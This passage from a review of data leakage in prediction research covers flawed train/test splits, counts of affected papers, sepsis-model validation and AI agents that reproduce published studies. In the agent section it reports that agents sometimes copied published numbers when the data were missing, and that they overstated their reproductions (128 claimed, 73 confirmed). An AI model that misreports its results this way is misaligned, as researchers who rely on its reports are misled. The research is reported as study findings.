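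Even a 0.02 difference in AUC can matter, because many claims rest on margins of that size. Blair and Sambanis's theory-based model of civil war beat one of its rivals by 0.03. Duplicates alone can create such a margin. In the same benchmark, copied test cases raised the random forest's AUC by 0.026 and logistic regression's by only 0.007.

### Recordings cut into segments

Public datasets have usually lost the identifiers showing which rows belong to the same person. Roth could therefore test dependence between rows on only one dataset, of ad clicks, where it added 0.01. The flaw is much more harmful in medical recordings.

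Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, measured how much leakage inflates accuracy, using three public collections of brain-wave recordings from people with schizophrenia and healthy people. Researchers usually cut each recording into short segments to get more training data. The Warsaw collection has only 28 people, but 12 minutes from each person gives about 4,000 five-second segments in total. The flawed version of the experiment split the segments at random between training and test data, and the sound version kept each person's segments together. The table gives the accuracy of two of the models, a set of decision trees and a large model already trained on other brain recordings.

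| Collection | People | Trees, flawed | Trees, sound | Pre-trained model, flawed | Pre-trained model, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow | 84 | 95% | 82% | 96% | 83% |
| Warsaw | 28 | 97% | 65% | 98% | 73% |
| Budapest | 77 | 94% | 65% | 89% | 59% |

A third model, a neural network designed for images, lost between 4 and 28 points when Racz and Csukly corrected the split. They found that the flawed scores were so high because segments from one person closely resemble each other, while segments from patients and healthy people overlap. The models could therefore match a segment to a person in the training set and output that person's diagnosis.

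Racz and Csukly also tested the selection error separately, using one set of averaged measurements per person so that nobody could be in both the training and test data. Selecting predictors on everyone's data raised the accuracy by 7 to 10 points. They didn't tune any of the models, so a careful team might get higher scores than these with a sound method.

### Counting the affected papers

Kapoor and Narayanan counted flawed papers by collecting reviews in which researchers had documented errors in prediction studies in their own field, then adding up the affected papers. Their 2023 article lists 22 reviews from 17 fields, covering 294 affected papers. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's page had 41 reviews from 30 fields and 648 affected papers. Every review found some form of leakage.

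The increase from 294 to 648 does not mean that errors became more common. The list grows whenever Kapoor and Narayanan add a review, and the reviews on it date from 2001 to 2024. A single review of papers on law contributes 156 of the 648. These are some of the reviews that state how many papers they examined:

| Field | Year of review | Papers examined | Papers with errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
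| Law | 2023 | 171 | 156 | 91% |
| Neuropsychiatry | 2020 | 100 | 53 | 53% |
| Radiology | 2021 | 62 | 16 | 26% |
| Software engineering | 2018 | 58 | 11 | 19% |
| Neuroimaging | 2021 | 122 | 18 | 15% |

The law papers gave models predictors they should not have had, trained them on later data than they were tested on, or used training cases that were not independent of the test cases. The only error in the software engineering papers was training on later data than the test data.

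Kapoor and Narayanan call their total a lower bound because fields use different words for the same errors, so no search could find every review, and because most reviewers read only the articles.

The total also isn't an error rate for science as a whole. Twenty of the 41 reviews give the number of papers examined, and together they found errors in 560 of 1,014, or 55%. Without the review of law papers, the figure is 404 of 843, or 48%. But a review that found no errors would not be on the list, and people tend to review a field when they already suspect a problem. The reviewers also used different standards. Some counted only papers without a test set, while others included subtle bias in the choice of test cases. The share in an average field could be well below half, although errors hidden in code would push it up.

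#### Newer reviews

Racz and Csukly also read 95 papers on detecting schizophrenia from brain waves. They found that 41 had split the data by segment and 34 had selected predictors on all the data. Fourteen had done both, so 61 papers (64%) had at least one of these errors. The median of the best reported accuracies was 97% for flawed evaluations and 86% for sound ones. Only three papers had released their code.

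Leakage may be less common in research on Alzheimer's disease. Young, Gates and colleagues (2025), in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, rated 6 of 44 studies at high risk of leakage, 11 as unclear and 27 at low risk. Average accuracy was 97% in the high-risk group, 91% in the unclear group and 79% in the low-risk group. This pattern suggests some of the unclear studies had leaks too.

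Young and colleagues also report that the high-risk share fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023. However, the earlier period contains only three studies, two of them high-risk. The improvement may be real, but this review is weak evidence for it.

*Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* (2026) gives the most reassuring figure, with 85 of 91 studies at low risk of leakage. The reviewers relied on the studies' own descriptions of how they handled data. Such a check would have missed many of the errors in the re-run papers, including the leak in the civil war data file.

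A study's rating can depend as much on the reviewers' criteria as on the study itself. Singh and colleagues reviewed 114 studies on detecting bleeding in images from swallowed cameras and found only 2.9% at high risk for their internal validation. *Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Gastrointestinal Bleeding Detection in Capsule Endoscopy* (2026) covers 15 studies, 12 of them also in that review. Its reviewers used stricter criteria and rated only two of the 15 at low risk for validation.

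Some reviews rate "risk of bias", which is broader than leakage. Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026), in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, rated 164 of 169 studies at high risk of bias in their evaluation and none at low risk overall. A high rating means a weakness in the study could have distorted the result, but it doesn't show that the score is wrong. They also found that 122 of the 169 studies identified kidney disease that patients already had, and only 46 predicted a later outcome. A score from one of the 122 can be correct without being evidence that doctors could detect the disease early.

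### Why some scores collapse

In ordinary data tables, a planted error typically adds between 0.02 and 0.05 to the AUC. But when Hornaday and colleagues fixed the leak in their study of premature birth, the neural network's AUC fell by 0.30. In the first civil war paper, a random forest's score fell by about as much.

Small samples explain part of the difference. In Roth's experiments, over-sampling before the split added 0.247 with 50 rows and 0.069 with 2,000. The reanalysed studies were also small, with 34 people in the study of suicidal thoughts, 165 women in the study of a blood test for premature birth, and 19 outbreaks in the first civil war paper's test on later years. But sample size can't explain all of the difference. The same error added an average of 0.177 with 200 rows in Roth's experiments, but 0.47 when the Ghent team used random predictors for 300 recordings.

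The Ghent data contained no real signal, which seems to matter at least as much as the sample size. An AUC can't go above 1, so a leak has little room to raise a score that is already high. The sound models in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* had an average AUC of 0.90, and the error in target encoding raised it by 0.024, about a quarter of the possible increase. The same error added 0.098 on a survey about extramarital affairs, where the sound model had an AUC of 0.70, and almost nothing on a wine dataset with an AUC of 0.997. Rosenblatt and colleagues found the same pattern when predicting age and attention problems. Researchers tend to re-run studies of outcomes that are hard to predict, such as suicidal thoughts and premature birth, so leaks in those studies had plenty of room to raise the score.

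The same kind of error can also bias results by very different amounts. In Roth's datasets, selecting predictors on all the data added only 0.001 to the AUC where there were more cases than predictors, but 0.018 on average, and up to 0.10, where there was more than one predictor for every ten cases. Gene and brain-scan studies often have dozens of predictors per person. With 500 random predictors and 100 cases, Hassanat and Altarawneh found that selecting ten predictors on all the data produced an apparent R² (the share of the variation in the outcome that a model explains) of 0.27. On new data, the R² was −0.44, which is worse than always guessing the average.

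Filling in missing values is another example. The planted versions used the median and left out 20% of the values. The civil war program used the outcome to fill in more than 95% of the test data.

It is less clear whether several flaws together cause the collapses. Roth planted four errors at once, and in 91.8% of the datasets their combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Roth's explanation, that the strongest error sets a ceiling, can't fully explain this. The strongest of four errors must account for at least a quarter of the sum, but the median combined effect was only 3% of it. Something else must have lowered the combined effect, so the experiment is weak evidence about studies with several errors. In the video-quality models that Götz-Hahn and colleagues rebuilt, two leaks together added far more than the sum of their separate effects, because one made the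 other more useful to the model. But a single error was enough to cause the collapse in the premature-birth studies and in Racz and Csukly's recordings.

The choice of papers also exaggerates the contrast between planted-error experiments and surveys. The experiments include all the datasets in which the error had no effect, whereas people rarely re-run a paper with an unremarkable score. When Kapoor and Narayanan chose civil war papers by a rule, they found errors in only four of the 12, and the best complex model's AUC fell by as much as 0.30 in only one of those.

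Racz and Csukly's experiments show how this selection works. Each of the three models they tested on segments scored highest on the Warsaw recordings under the flawed split, and correcting the split lowered that accuracy by at least 25 points. On the Moscow recordings, the correction lowered accuracy by 4 to 13 points. A sceptic who re-ran only each model's most impressive result would have found a large drop every time.

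## Reanalysis by AI agents

Re-running only the most suspicious papers gives a distorted picture, but few people have time to re-run the rest. Shah spent six months on a single earthquake study. An AI agent (a language model that can write and run code, read the output and choose its next step) might be able to check every paper with shared code and data. It would have to reproduce the reported numbers and then notice any that are wrong, which is harder. Staff at *Political Analysis* reproduced the numbers in the 2016 civil war study but did not discover its errors.

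### Recovering the reported numbers

Siegel, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *CORE-Bench*, tested agents on 90 published papers in computer science, medicine and social science. The papers came from CodeOcean, a website where researchers post code and data in packages that others can run. The team chose from 5,090 packages using ten criteria, including that a package run in under 45 minutes and give nearly the same results each time. They wrote questions about each program's output, such as the test accuracy of a model. At the hardest level, an agent gets the code, the data and a short file of instructions. To pass, it has to install the right software, work out which command to run and answer every question correctly.

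To check the answers, the team ran every package three times by hand. If the three results had a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$, it accepted any answer in the range where a fourth run should fall 95% of the time. By the usual formula, that range is

$$m \pm 4.30\,s\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{3}} \approx m \pm 5.0\,s$$

If the runs gave 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82, any answer from 0.76 to 0.86 would count as correct. Only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary between runs, so an agent usually has to match the result exactly.

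CORE-Bench marks an agent's answer correct if it matches the output of the paper's code. Siegel and colleagues left out irreproducible papers because they wanted to test whether agents could run code, not whether the papers were correct. If a program over-samples its data before splitting them into training and test sets, an agent that reports the inflated AUC is marked correct.

The best agent in 2024 solved 21% of the hardest tasks in CORE-Bench, and a year later *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) still listed GPT-5 at 27%. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, has since achieved a much better result by running Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, a program that lets the model work directly on a computer, instead of the benchmark's own software. In response, the Princeton team declared the benchmark solved in a post titled *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

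In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the agents' logs and found 15 tasks with errors, such as a wrong official answer. Another 20 tasks allowed shortcuts, such as copying a result already stored in the package. The best agent solved all 39 tasks in the corrected version. Two agents also solved all 19 tasks in a new set, drawn mostly from physics, engineering and economics.

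Files from other websites are often messier than CodeOcean's. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 54 papers whose results they had already reproduced by hand, after removing the titles and authors' names. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, answered 93.4% of 221 questions correctly and got everything right for 78% of the papers. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, answered 62.1% correctly and got everything right for 36%. Removing the names probably made the test fairer, since on CORE-Bench's social science papers both agents scored 100% with the names visible, but 88.9% and 76.5% without them.

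In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) had an agent read 20 published studies of SEER, a large American cancer registry, and write its own code to recover the results. It reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 claims, with a tolerance of 5% for numbers. Of the 420 claims it could not reproduce, 251 failed because of data problems, mostly unavailable data, and 48 because of the agent's own mistakes.

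Machine learning papers are harder to reproduce because an agent may have to train a model. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) picked one central result from each of 100 papers presented at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. The best agent reproduced 41% of the results when the original researchers had released their code, data and trained model. The best rate was 27% when the agent had to train the model, and 15% when it also had to write the code. These rates understate what current agents can do, because the team left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money. Nobody reproduced the papers by hand, so a few of the failures may be due to flaws in the papers.

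### An audit with planted flaws

Testing whether a system notices errors requires cases with known errors. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, made such cases from the records of a trial of 19,435 stroke patients. They trained four types of model, from logistic regression to a neural network, to predict death within six months and, separately, death or dependency at six months. They then made three copies of each of the eight models and planted one flaw in every copy, so the audit covered 24 flawed models and 8 clean ones.

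GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited each prediction model three times, in separate sessions that took a median of 16 minutes. It could invent patients and see the risk the prediction model calculated for them, but it could not see that model's code or any real patient's record. Liu and Yang set the rules for judging its answers beforehand, and a program applied them.

Two of the flaws shifted the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 1. Lowering the log-odds by 1 turns a predicted risk of 50% into 27%.

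| Planted flaw | What Liu and Yang changed | Sessions that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk too low for one group | Lowered the log-odds by 1 for patients who met two or three conditions | 24 of 24 |
| Reversed effect | Made an established risk factor, such as age, reduce the predicted risk | 21 of 24 |
| Implausible jump | Shifted the log-odds by 1 above some age, blood pressure or time since the stroke | 24 of 24 |

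The agents found the flaw in 69 of 72 sessions, or 96%. All three misses involved the same model, in which Liu and Yang had reversed a factor with only a small effect. Since the three sessions on each model always agreed, the result is effectively 23 of 24 flaws found, with a 95% interval of 80% to 99%.

The auditor raised many false alarms. It reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 sessions on clean models, and averaged 17 per session. Across all the models, the program could check 1,089 reports, and 60% of them failed. Most of the failed reports described something real but small. For instance, models built from decision trees predict in steps, and the auditor listed many tiny steps as problems. But 15% of the checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model.

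The order of the list helps only if the model has a serious flaw. When the auditor found the planted flaw, it almost always listed it first. On the clean models, the first problem listed passed the check in only 6 sessions, and in 11 the program found no trace of it.

The prompt did not mention planted flaws, but it asked for the three kinds of problem that Liu and Yang had planted. A simple script they wrote to look for those kinds found all 24. The test therefore doesn't show what a language model would find if nobody told it what to look for.

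None of the planted flaws was leakage, which querying a model would rarely expose. A model trained on its own test patients can still give sensible predictions for new ones, because the error is in its test score. Leakage through an illegitimate predictor is an exception. An auditor who invented two patients identical except for a prescription for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, would see the predicted risk of high blood pressure jump.

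### Errors in code and papers

Most leaks are visible only to someone who reads the code. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured how well a language model finds faults by reading short scientific programs. Tests written by scientists had classified 81 programs as defective and 150 as correct. The model read each program eight times, and Dong counted a program as flagged if any reading found a serious fault. The model flagged 88% of the defective programs but also 69% of the correct ones. When Dong rewrote the instructions to focus on the one step each program was meant to carry out, the figures fell to 73% and 36%. Some of the flags on programs classified as correct may be justified, because the scientists' tests and instructions contain mistakes.

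Suppose an auditor with the lower pair of rates checked 12 papers, four of them flawed, as in the civil war literature. It would flag about

$$0.73 \times 4 \approx 2.9 \text{ flawed papers} \quad\text{and}\quad 0.36 \times 8 \approx 2.9 \text{ sound ones}$$

so half of its accusations would be wrong. If flaws were rarer, the share would be higher.

Dong also tested reports with false results. A simple program that traced each number to its source file caught all 49 reports that disagreed with their files. It caught none of the 25 in which the report, the results file and the log all had the same false number. The language model flagged 23 of those 25, so it can catch false results that a check for matching numbers misses.

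Results are better for whole papers. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured how many known errors language models could find in papers that evaluate public policies. By February 2026 the best models found five errors in six, up from about 30% eighteen months earlier. In July 2026 a model found 99% of the errors in papers with a single error. The lowest cost of finding half the errors also fell about 90-fold within a year. They measured false alarms with a different model from the one that found 99%, so the two results don't describe the same system.

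There is less evidence on leakage. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), several language models independently concluded that a gesture-recognition study did not support its claim about people outside its training data. The test covered only one study, which had a known flaw, so it doesn't measure how often the models would wrongly report flaws in sound studies.

### Thousands of papers at a time

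In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran a language model on the shared files of 4,452 articles from five economics journals. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles, or 78%. A discrepancy can be a small mismatch in an appendix, so the 78% is not the share of articles with wrong conclusions. Schwartz did the work as a contractor for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

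Machine learning researchers organized a similar effort for papers accepted at the ICML conference in 2026. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people used agents to examine 2,226 papers in 19 days. They confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers, judged at least one claim false or contested in 23%, and reproduced 266 papers completely. Separate teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, so many of the re-runs probably contained mistakes.

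Reanalysis by AI agents costs little. In *RECLAIM*, an attempt cost $12.21 on average, which came to $66 per confirmed reproduction. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) reports about $34 in model fees and an estimated four- to sixfold saving in researchers' effort.

Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomized experiment to measure how much time an agent saves. Five of them tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, in 25 sessions with an agent and 25 without. The sessions without an agent took 2.1 times as long, and five of those sessions hit the three-hour limit, while no assisted session did. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent needed no help. The experiment did not test whether the reproductions were correct.

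*LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) points out that everyone benefits from checking, but the burden falls on the person who does it. Agents could reduce that burden, since a journal could have one re-run every submission for less than the value of a reviewer's afternoon.

### Stopping when the number matches

An agent that knows the published number may work towards it. Ten of Alizadeh and colleagues' questions had no answer because data or code were missing, and Claude Code and Codex always recognized this when they had only the files. When they also had the paper, they sometimes copied the published number, so accuracy on these questions fell to 63% for Claude Code and 90% for Codex. When a prompt told them to look for the analysis closest to the published one, accuracy was 70% for Claude Code and 60% for Codex.

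*Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) describes Artisan, an agent that works without seeing the expected results. An automatic judge guides it and rejects scripts that copy stored numbers. Artisan reproduced 44 of 60 tables from software engineering papers. This design prevents copying, but an agent that reproduces an AUC of 0.95 by running the analysis may still stop before investigating why the score is so high, which is the correct next step in a study with leakage.

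Agents also overestimate their own success. In *RECLAIM*, they claimed to have reproduced 128 results, but a separate model that examined the evidence confirmed 73. A second agent can catch some of these mistakes. In *ReproBridge* (2026), people checked 818 outcomes of attempted reproductions and found 39 invalid. Codex had caught 31 of these and Claude 24, and each had wrongly rejected only four valid ones.

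### False accusations

A failed run is weak evidence against a paper. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, used an agent to check 133 results from 36 conference papers before publication. The agent could not reproduce 85 of them, but it judged that 68 of these failures did not justify a request to the authors, for example because the data might be private or the computation too large for the conference to repeat. Human reviewers approved 20 requests for clarification or repairs and closed all of them after the authors replied.

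Dong, Zhang and Zheng also report that the organizers of the ICML project had to withdraw an accusation. The re-run had seemed to refute a paper's result, but it had compared running times in different units.

Reanalysis with different methods has the same problem. In the cancer registry study, the agent also looked for reasonable alternative choices that would change a conclusion, and flagged 55 of 579 findings. Experts reviewed ten of these. In nine, the alternative did not establish a meaningful change, and the tenth needed further review. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) reports errors in its own agents' reanalyses of 49 papers. After the final round of checks, 108 serious problems remained, 14 of which could change an estimate.

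### What the shared files leave out

Agents depend on shared files even more than people do, because an agent can't call a colleague who remembers how the data were cleaned. In *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026) report on 67 teams that tried to reproduce 64 articles from a leading psychology journal. The teams fully reproduced 58.2% of the articles when they started from the original authors' final datasets, and 28.4% when they started from the raw data.

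Leaks often occur in the steps between the raw data and the final dataset. The civil war dataset that Wang reused already contained a leak, so an agent that re-ran Wang's code on it would only have reproduced the inflated score. To find the leak, the agent would have needed the older dataset, which still had its missing values, and a reason to compare the two.

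## Tests on new data

Re-running a study, however well it is done, uses only the cases that the original researchers collected. If those cases all came from one hospital with unusually healthy patients, even a corrected score describes only patients like them. Re-running also can't enlarge a test set that is too small, such as Blair and Sambanis's, which has 11 outbreaks of war. When many teams try out methods on the same public dataset for years and the field keeps the most successful ones, those methods may owe part of their success to quirks of that dataset. This amounts to choosing the best of many models on the test set, but the code of any one paper can be free of errors because the losing models are in other papers.

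New cases can expose all of these problems, but a disappointing score on new cases often has several possible explanations.

### A sepsis model already in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

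In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and got an AUC of 0.63. The sample included 2,552 cases of sepsis, so chance can't explain the gap between this AUC and the higher one the developer had reported. With an alert at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations and caught 843 of the cases, so about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

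Epic told Tech Brew (*A disease-flagging medical algorithm performs “substantially worse” than reported*, 2021) that the test lacked the validation and tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. Refitting the model to Michigan's patients might have helped, but adjusting the alert threshold could not have raised the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

Epic and the Michigan researchers had also measured different things. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used a definition closer to the government's and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis was not the useful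 one, but he did not think its analysis was wrong.

In a study of nine hospitals, the Epic sepsis model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) report that the AUCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

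#### Separating the explanations

Epic's sepsis model is proprietary, and none of these teams re-ran its development data. Another Michigan group, including Jenna Wiens and Donna Tjandra, used a good substitute, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). They tested the model on 77,000 patients and changed only which predictions they counted. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only those made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

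The model and the hospital were the same throughout, so the fall from 0.87 to 0.53 came from timing. The model was probably picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, much as a prescription for a blood pressure drug reveals a diagnosis of high blood pressure. Since 0.87 is above Epic's own range, Michigan's patients can't simply have been too hard to rank. Timing could have produced Epic's published figures without any difference in population, though this doesn't prove that it did.

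#### The second version

Epic released a new model in August 2022. It had begun work on the model four months before the Michigan paper appeared. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) that the company also switched to Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis. Hospitals can fit the new version to their own patients.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had fitted it locally. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. Counting only the predictions made before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis lowered the range slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90, so the new model no longer depends heavily on doctors' suspicions. False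 alarms remain common, since only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis at a threshold that catches 60% of cases. More than 100 organizations were still using the old version in August 2025.

The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 in the same study, although none of the 11 earlier results that Patel and colleagues pooled was above 0.72. The model hadn't changed, but this study included emergency patients who went home within hours, and most of them are easy to rank as low-risk. The choice of patients also made a large difference in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), where the new version had an AUC of 0.89 across all visits but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. With the same model and patients, the overall AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the definition of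 sepsis.

The unit of scoring can also change the AUC substantially. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) got an AUC of 0.86 when they took each patient's highest score and 0.62 when they judged every prediction separately. Someone testing a model on new data has about as much freedom in these choices as the original researchers had, so a difference between two AUCs means little unless both use the same outcome definition, kind of patients and unit of scoring.

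Some models perform about as well on new data as in their developers' tests. Epic's deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care, had a pooled AUC of 0.79 in outside tests and 0.80 in Epic's own.

### Rebuilt image benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had spent nearly a decade competing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs. Many had tuned their models directly on the test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each collection, repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

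Recht and colleagues considered three causes for the drop in accuracy: chance, years of tuning to the old test images, and some difference between the old and new images. Chance was too small to explain the drop, since the margin of error with 10,000 new ImageNet images is about one point. Tuning should have hurt the newest models most, because they came after the most tuning, but they lost the least. On CIFAR-10 the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a method from before the neural-network era fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The ranking of models hardly changed on either benchmark. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, though they couldn't exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

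Later work supports their explanation. The original ImageNet team had kept only images that most paid annotators agreed on, and Recht and colleagues matched their new images on this rate of agreement, using about ten annotators per image. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. Suppose eight of ten annotators accept a photograph from an unfiltered pool of mostly unclear ones. That score probably overstates how clear the photograph is, and ten other annotators would probably accept it less often. An ImageNet photograph with the same score is more likely to be clear, because it had already passed one filter. When 40 annotators rated each image again, they accepted ImageNet's images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this bias, only about 3.6 points of the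 average 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes a similar pattern that Roelofs and colleagues found in more than 100 Kaggle contests. Contestants can see a public ranking while they work, but a separate test set decides the final result. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that the public ranking was a very good guide to the final one.

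When every competitor tunes on the same test set, the ranking may still hold, but a model that does so alone can jump ahead. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) cites an experiment in which a single model, deliberately tuned on the test set, reached the top ranks of the ADMET leaderboards, which compare predictions of how drugs behave in the body. Many prediction studies are closer to that experiment, because researchers tune the new model but not the baseline. They also have far fewer cases. ImageNet's old test set had 50,000 images, while many teams have tried to predict premature birth from the same 300 uterine recordings.

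### Leaks after stomach surgery

After removing a stomach cancer, surgeons join the remaining parts of the gut, and the join sometimes leaks. These leaks can be fatal, so many teams have built models to predict them. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies. Only six models had scores on both their development data and new data. Their pooled AUC was 0.856 on the development data and 0.795 on new data.

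The difference between the inside and outside scores was not statistically significant (p = 0.199), but Sun and colleagues concluded that the models were overfitted. They may well be right, because their test treated the two sets of scores as unrelated groups, although both came from the same six models. All six scored lower outside, by between 0.002 and 0.12. If rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of all six falling would be 1 in 64.

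A score can fall like this without any mistake, though. For four of the six models, the inside score in the review's table comes from the training, derivation, development or main cohort, which suggests that the model was scored on patients it had learned from. Such a score is nearly always too high. For three of the six models, the table lists only one hospital as the data source, so the outside patients may not have been very different from the inside ones.

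One of the outside tests shows how little a small sample can settle. A random forest had an AUC of 0.90 at the hospital that developed it and 0.78 in 512 patients from four hospitals. But only 13 of the 512 had a leak, and Sun and colleagues estimated a 95% interval of 0.63 to 0.93, which includes the original 0.90. The width of the interval shrinks with the square root of the number of leaks, so narrowing it from ±0.15 to ±0.05 would take about nine times as many:

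$$13 \times \left(\frac{0.15}{0.05}\right)^2 = 117 \text{ leaks, or roughly } \frac{117}{0.025} \approx 4{,}700 \text{ patients}$$

### Why the original data still matter

Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.85 at the hospital that built it and 0.70 at another. The first team may have selected its predictors on all the data, including the test data, in which case the model was never better than 0.70 anywhere. Or the evaluation may have been sound, and the second hospital's patients may be sicker and harder to tell apart. The second hospital's result can't distinguish these explanations, but a re-run on the first hospital's data can. If predictors are selected only on the training data, the AUC will fall if the original selection inflated it and stay at 0.85 if the evaluation was sound.

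With a repaired score, a reanalyst can split the total fall in two:

$$\text{published} - \text{new} = (\text{published} - \text{repaired}) + (\text{repaired} - \text{new})$$

The score of Hornaday and colleagues' neural network for predicting premature birth fell by 0.33 between the leaky test in Calgary and the test in Detroit. The leak accounts for 0.30 of the fall and the move to another city for 0.03, which could easily be due to chance with 98 women.

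Where the original data are available, the re-run should come before a test on new data. It is usually much cheaper than collecting new cases, and its corrected score is the right figure for deciding how many new cases the test needs. A re-run of the 2017 brain-scan study could have shown how fragile its result was before the larger follow-up began.

Before testing on new data, the researcher should decide on the model, the definition of the outcome and the timing of predictions, and should then score the model and the baseline on the same cases. If the model's score falls, refitting the same type of model on part of the new data and testing it on the rest shows whether the method has failed or only the old weights have. If nobody can get the original data, the best substitute is to score the new cases with and without the suspected flaw, as Wiens and Tjandra's group did.

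| Re-run on the original data | Test on new data | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Published score holds | About the same | The claim holds for both groups, unless both datasets have the same flaw |
| Published score holds | Lower | The cases, definitions or measurements differ, or the original result owed something to luck or to years of tuning on shared data |
| Score falls after a repair | Close to the repaired score | The flaw inflated the published score |
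| Score falls after a repair | Close to the published score | The new data have the same flaw, or the repair removed real signal |

The result in the second row doesn't refute the original study, but it limits the claim to cases like the original ones. A new score clearly below even the repaired score suggests both that the original result was inflated and that the model generalizes poorly.

Agreement between the two checks is reassuring only if the new data were produced differently. Testing the high blood pressure model from Maine on the next year's records didn't expose its doubtful predictors, and testing it at a second hospital that records prescriptions the same way probably wouldn't have either.

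## What happens after a reanalysis contradicts a paper

A correct reanalysis changes a field only if other researchers hear of it and stop relying on the original. Researchers' beliefs are hard to observe, so most studies of whether this happens count citations. Nearly all of these studies cover experiments in psychology and economics, many of which other teams had repeated with new participants. None examines prediction models whose evaluation was later corrected, so they are only indirect evidence about prediction studies.

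### Do failed findings attract more citations?

In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) compared citations of 80 papers from leading psychology, economics and general science journals whose experiments had been repeated in three large projects. They counted a finding as replicated if the new experiment gave a statistically significant effect (p ≤ 0.05) in the same direction. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed this test had received an average of 153 more citations than those that passed, or about 16 more a year. The gap did not change after the failures became public. Of the later articles they read that cited the failed papers, only 12% acknowledged the failure.

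Before the experiments, experts who bet on the outcomes predicted fairly well which findings would fail. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy therefore suggest that reviewers are applying lower standards to interesting results, though they concede that their data can't test this.

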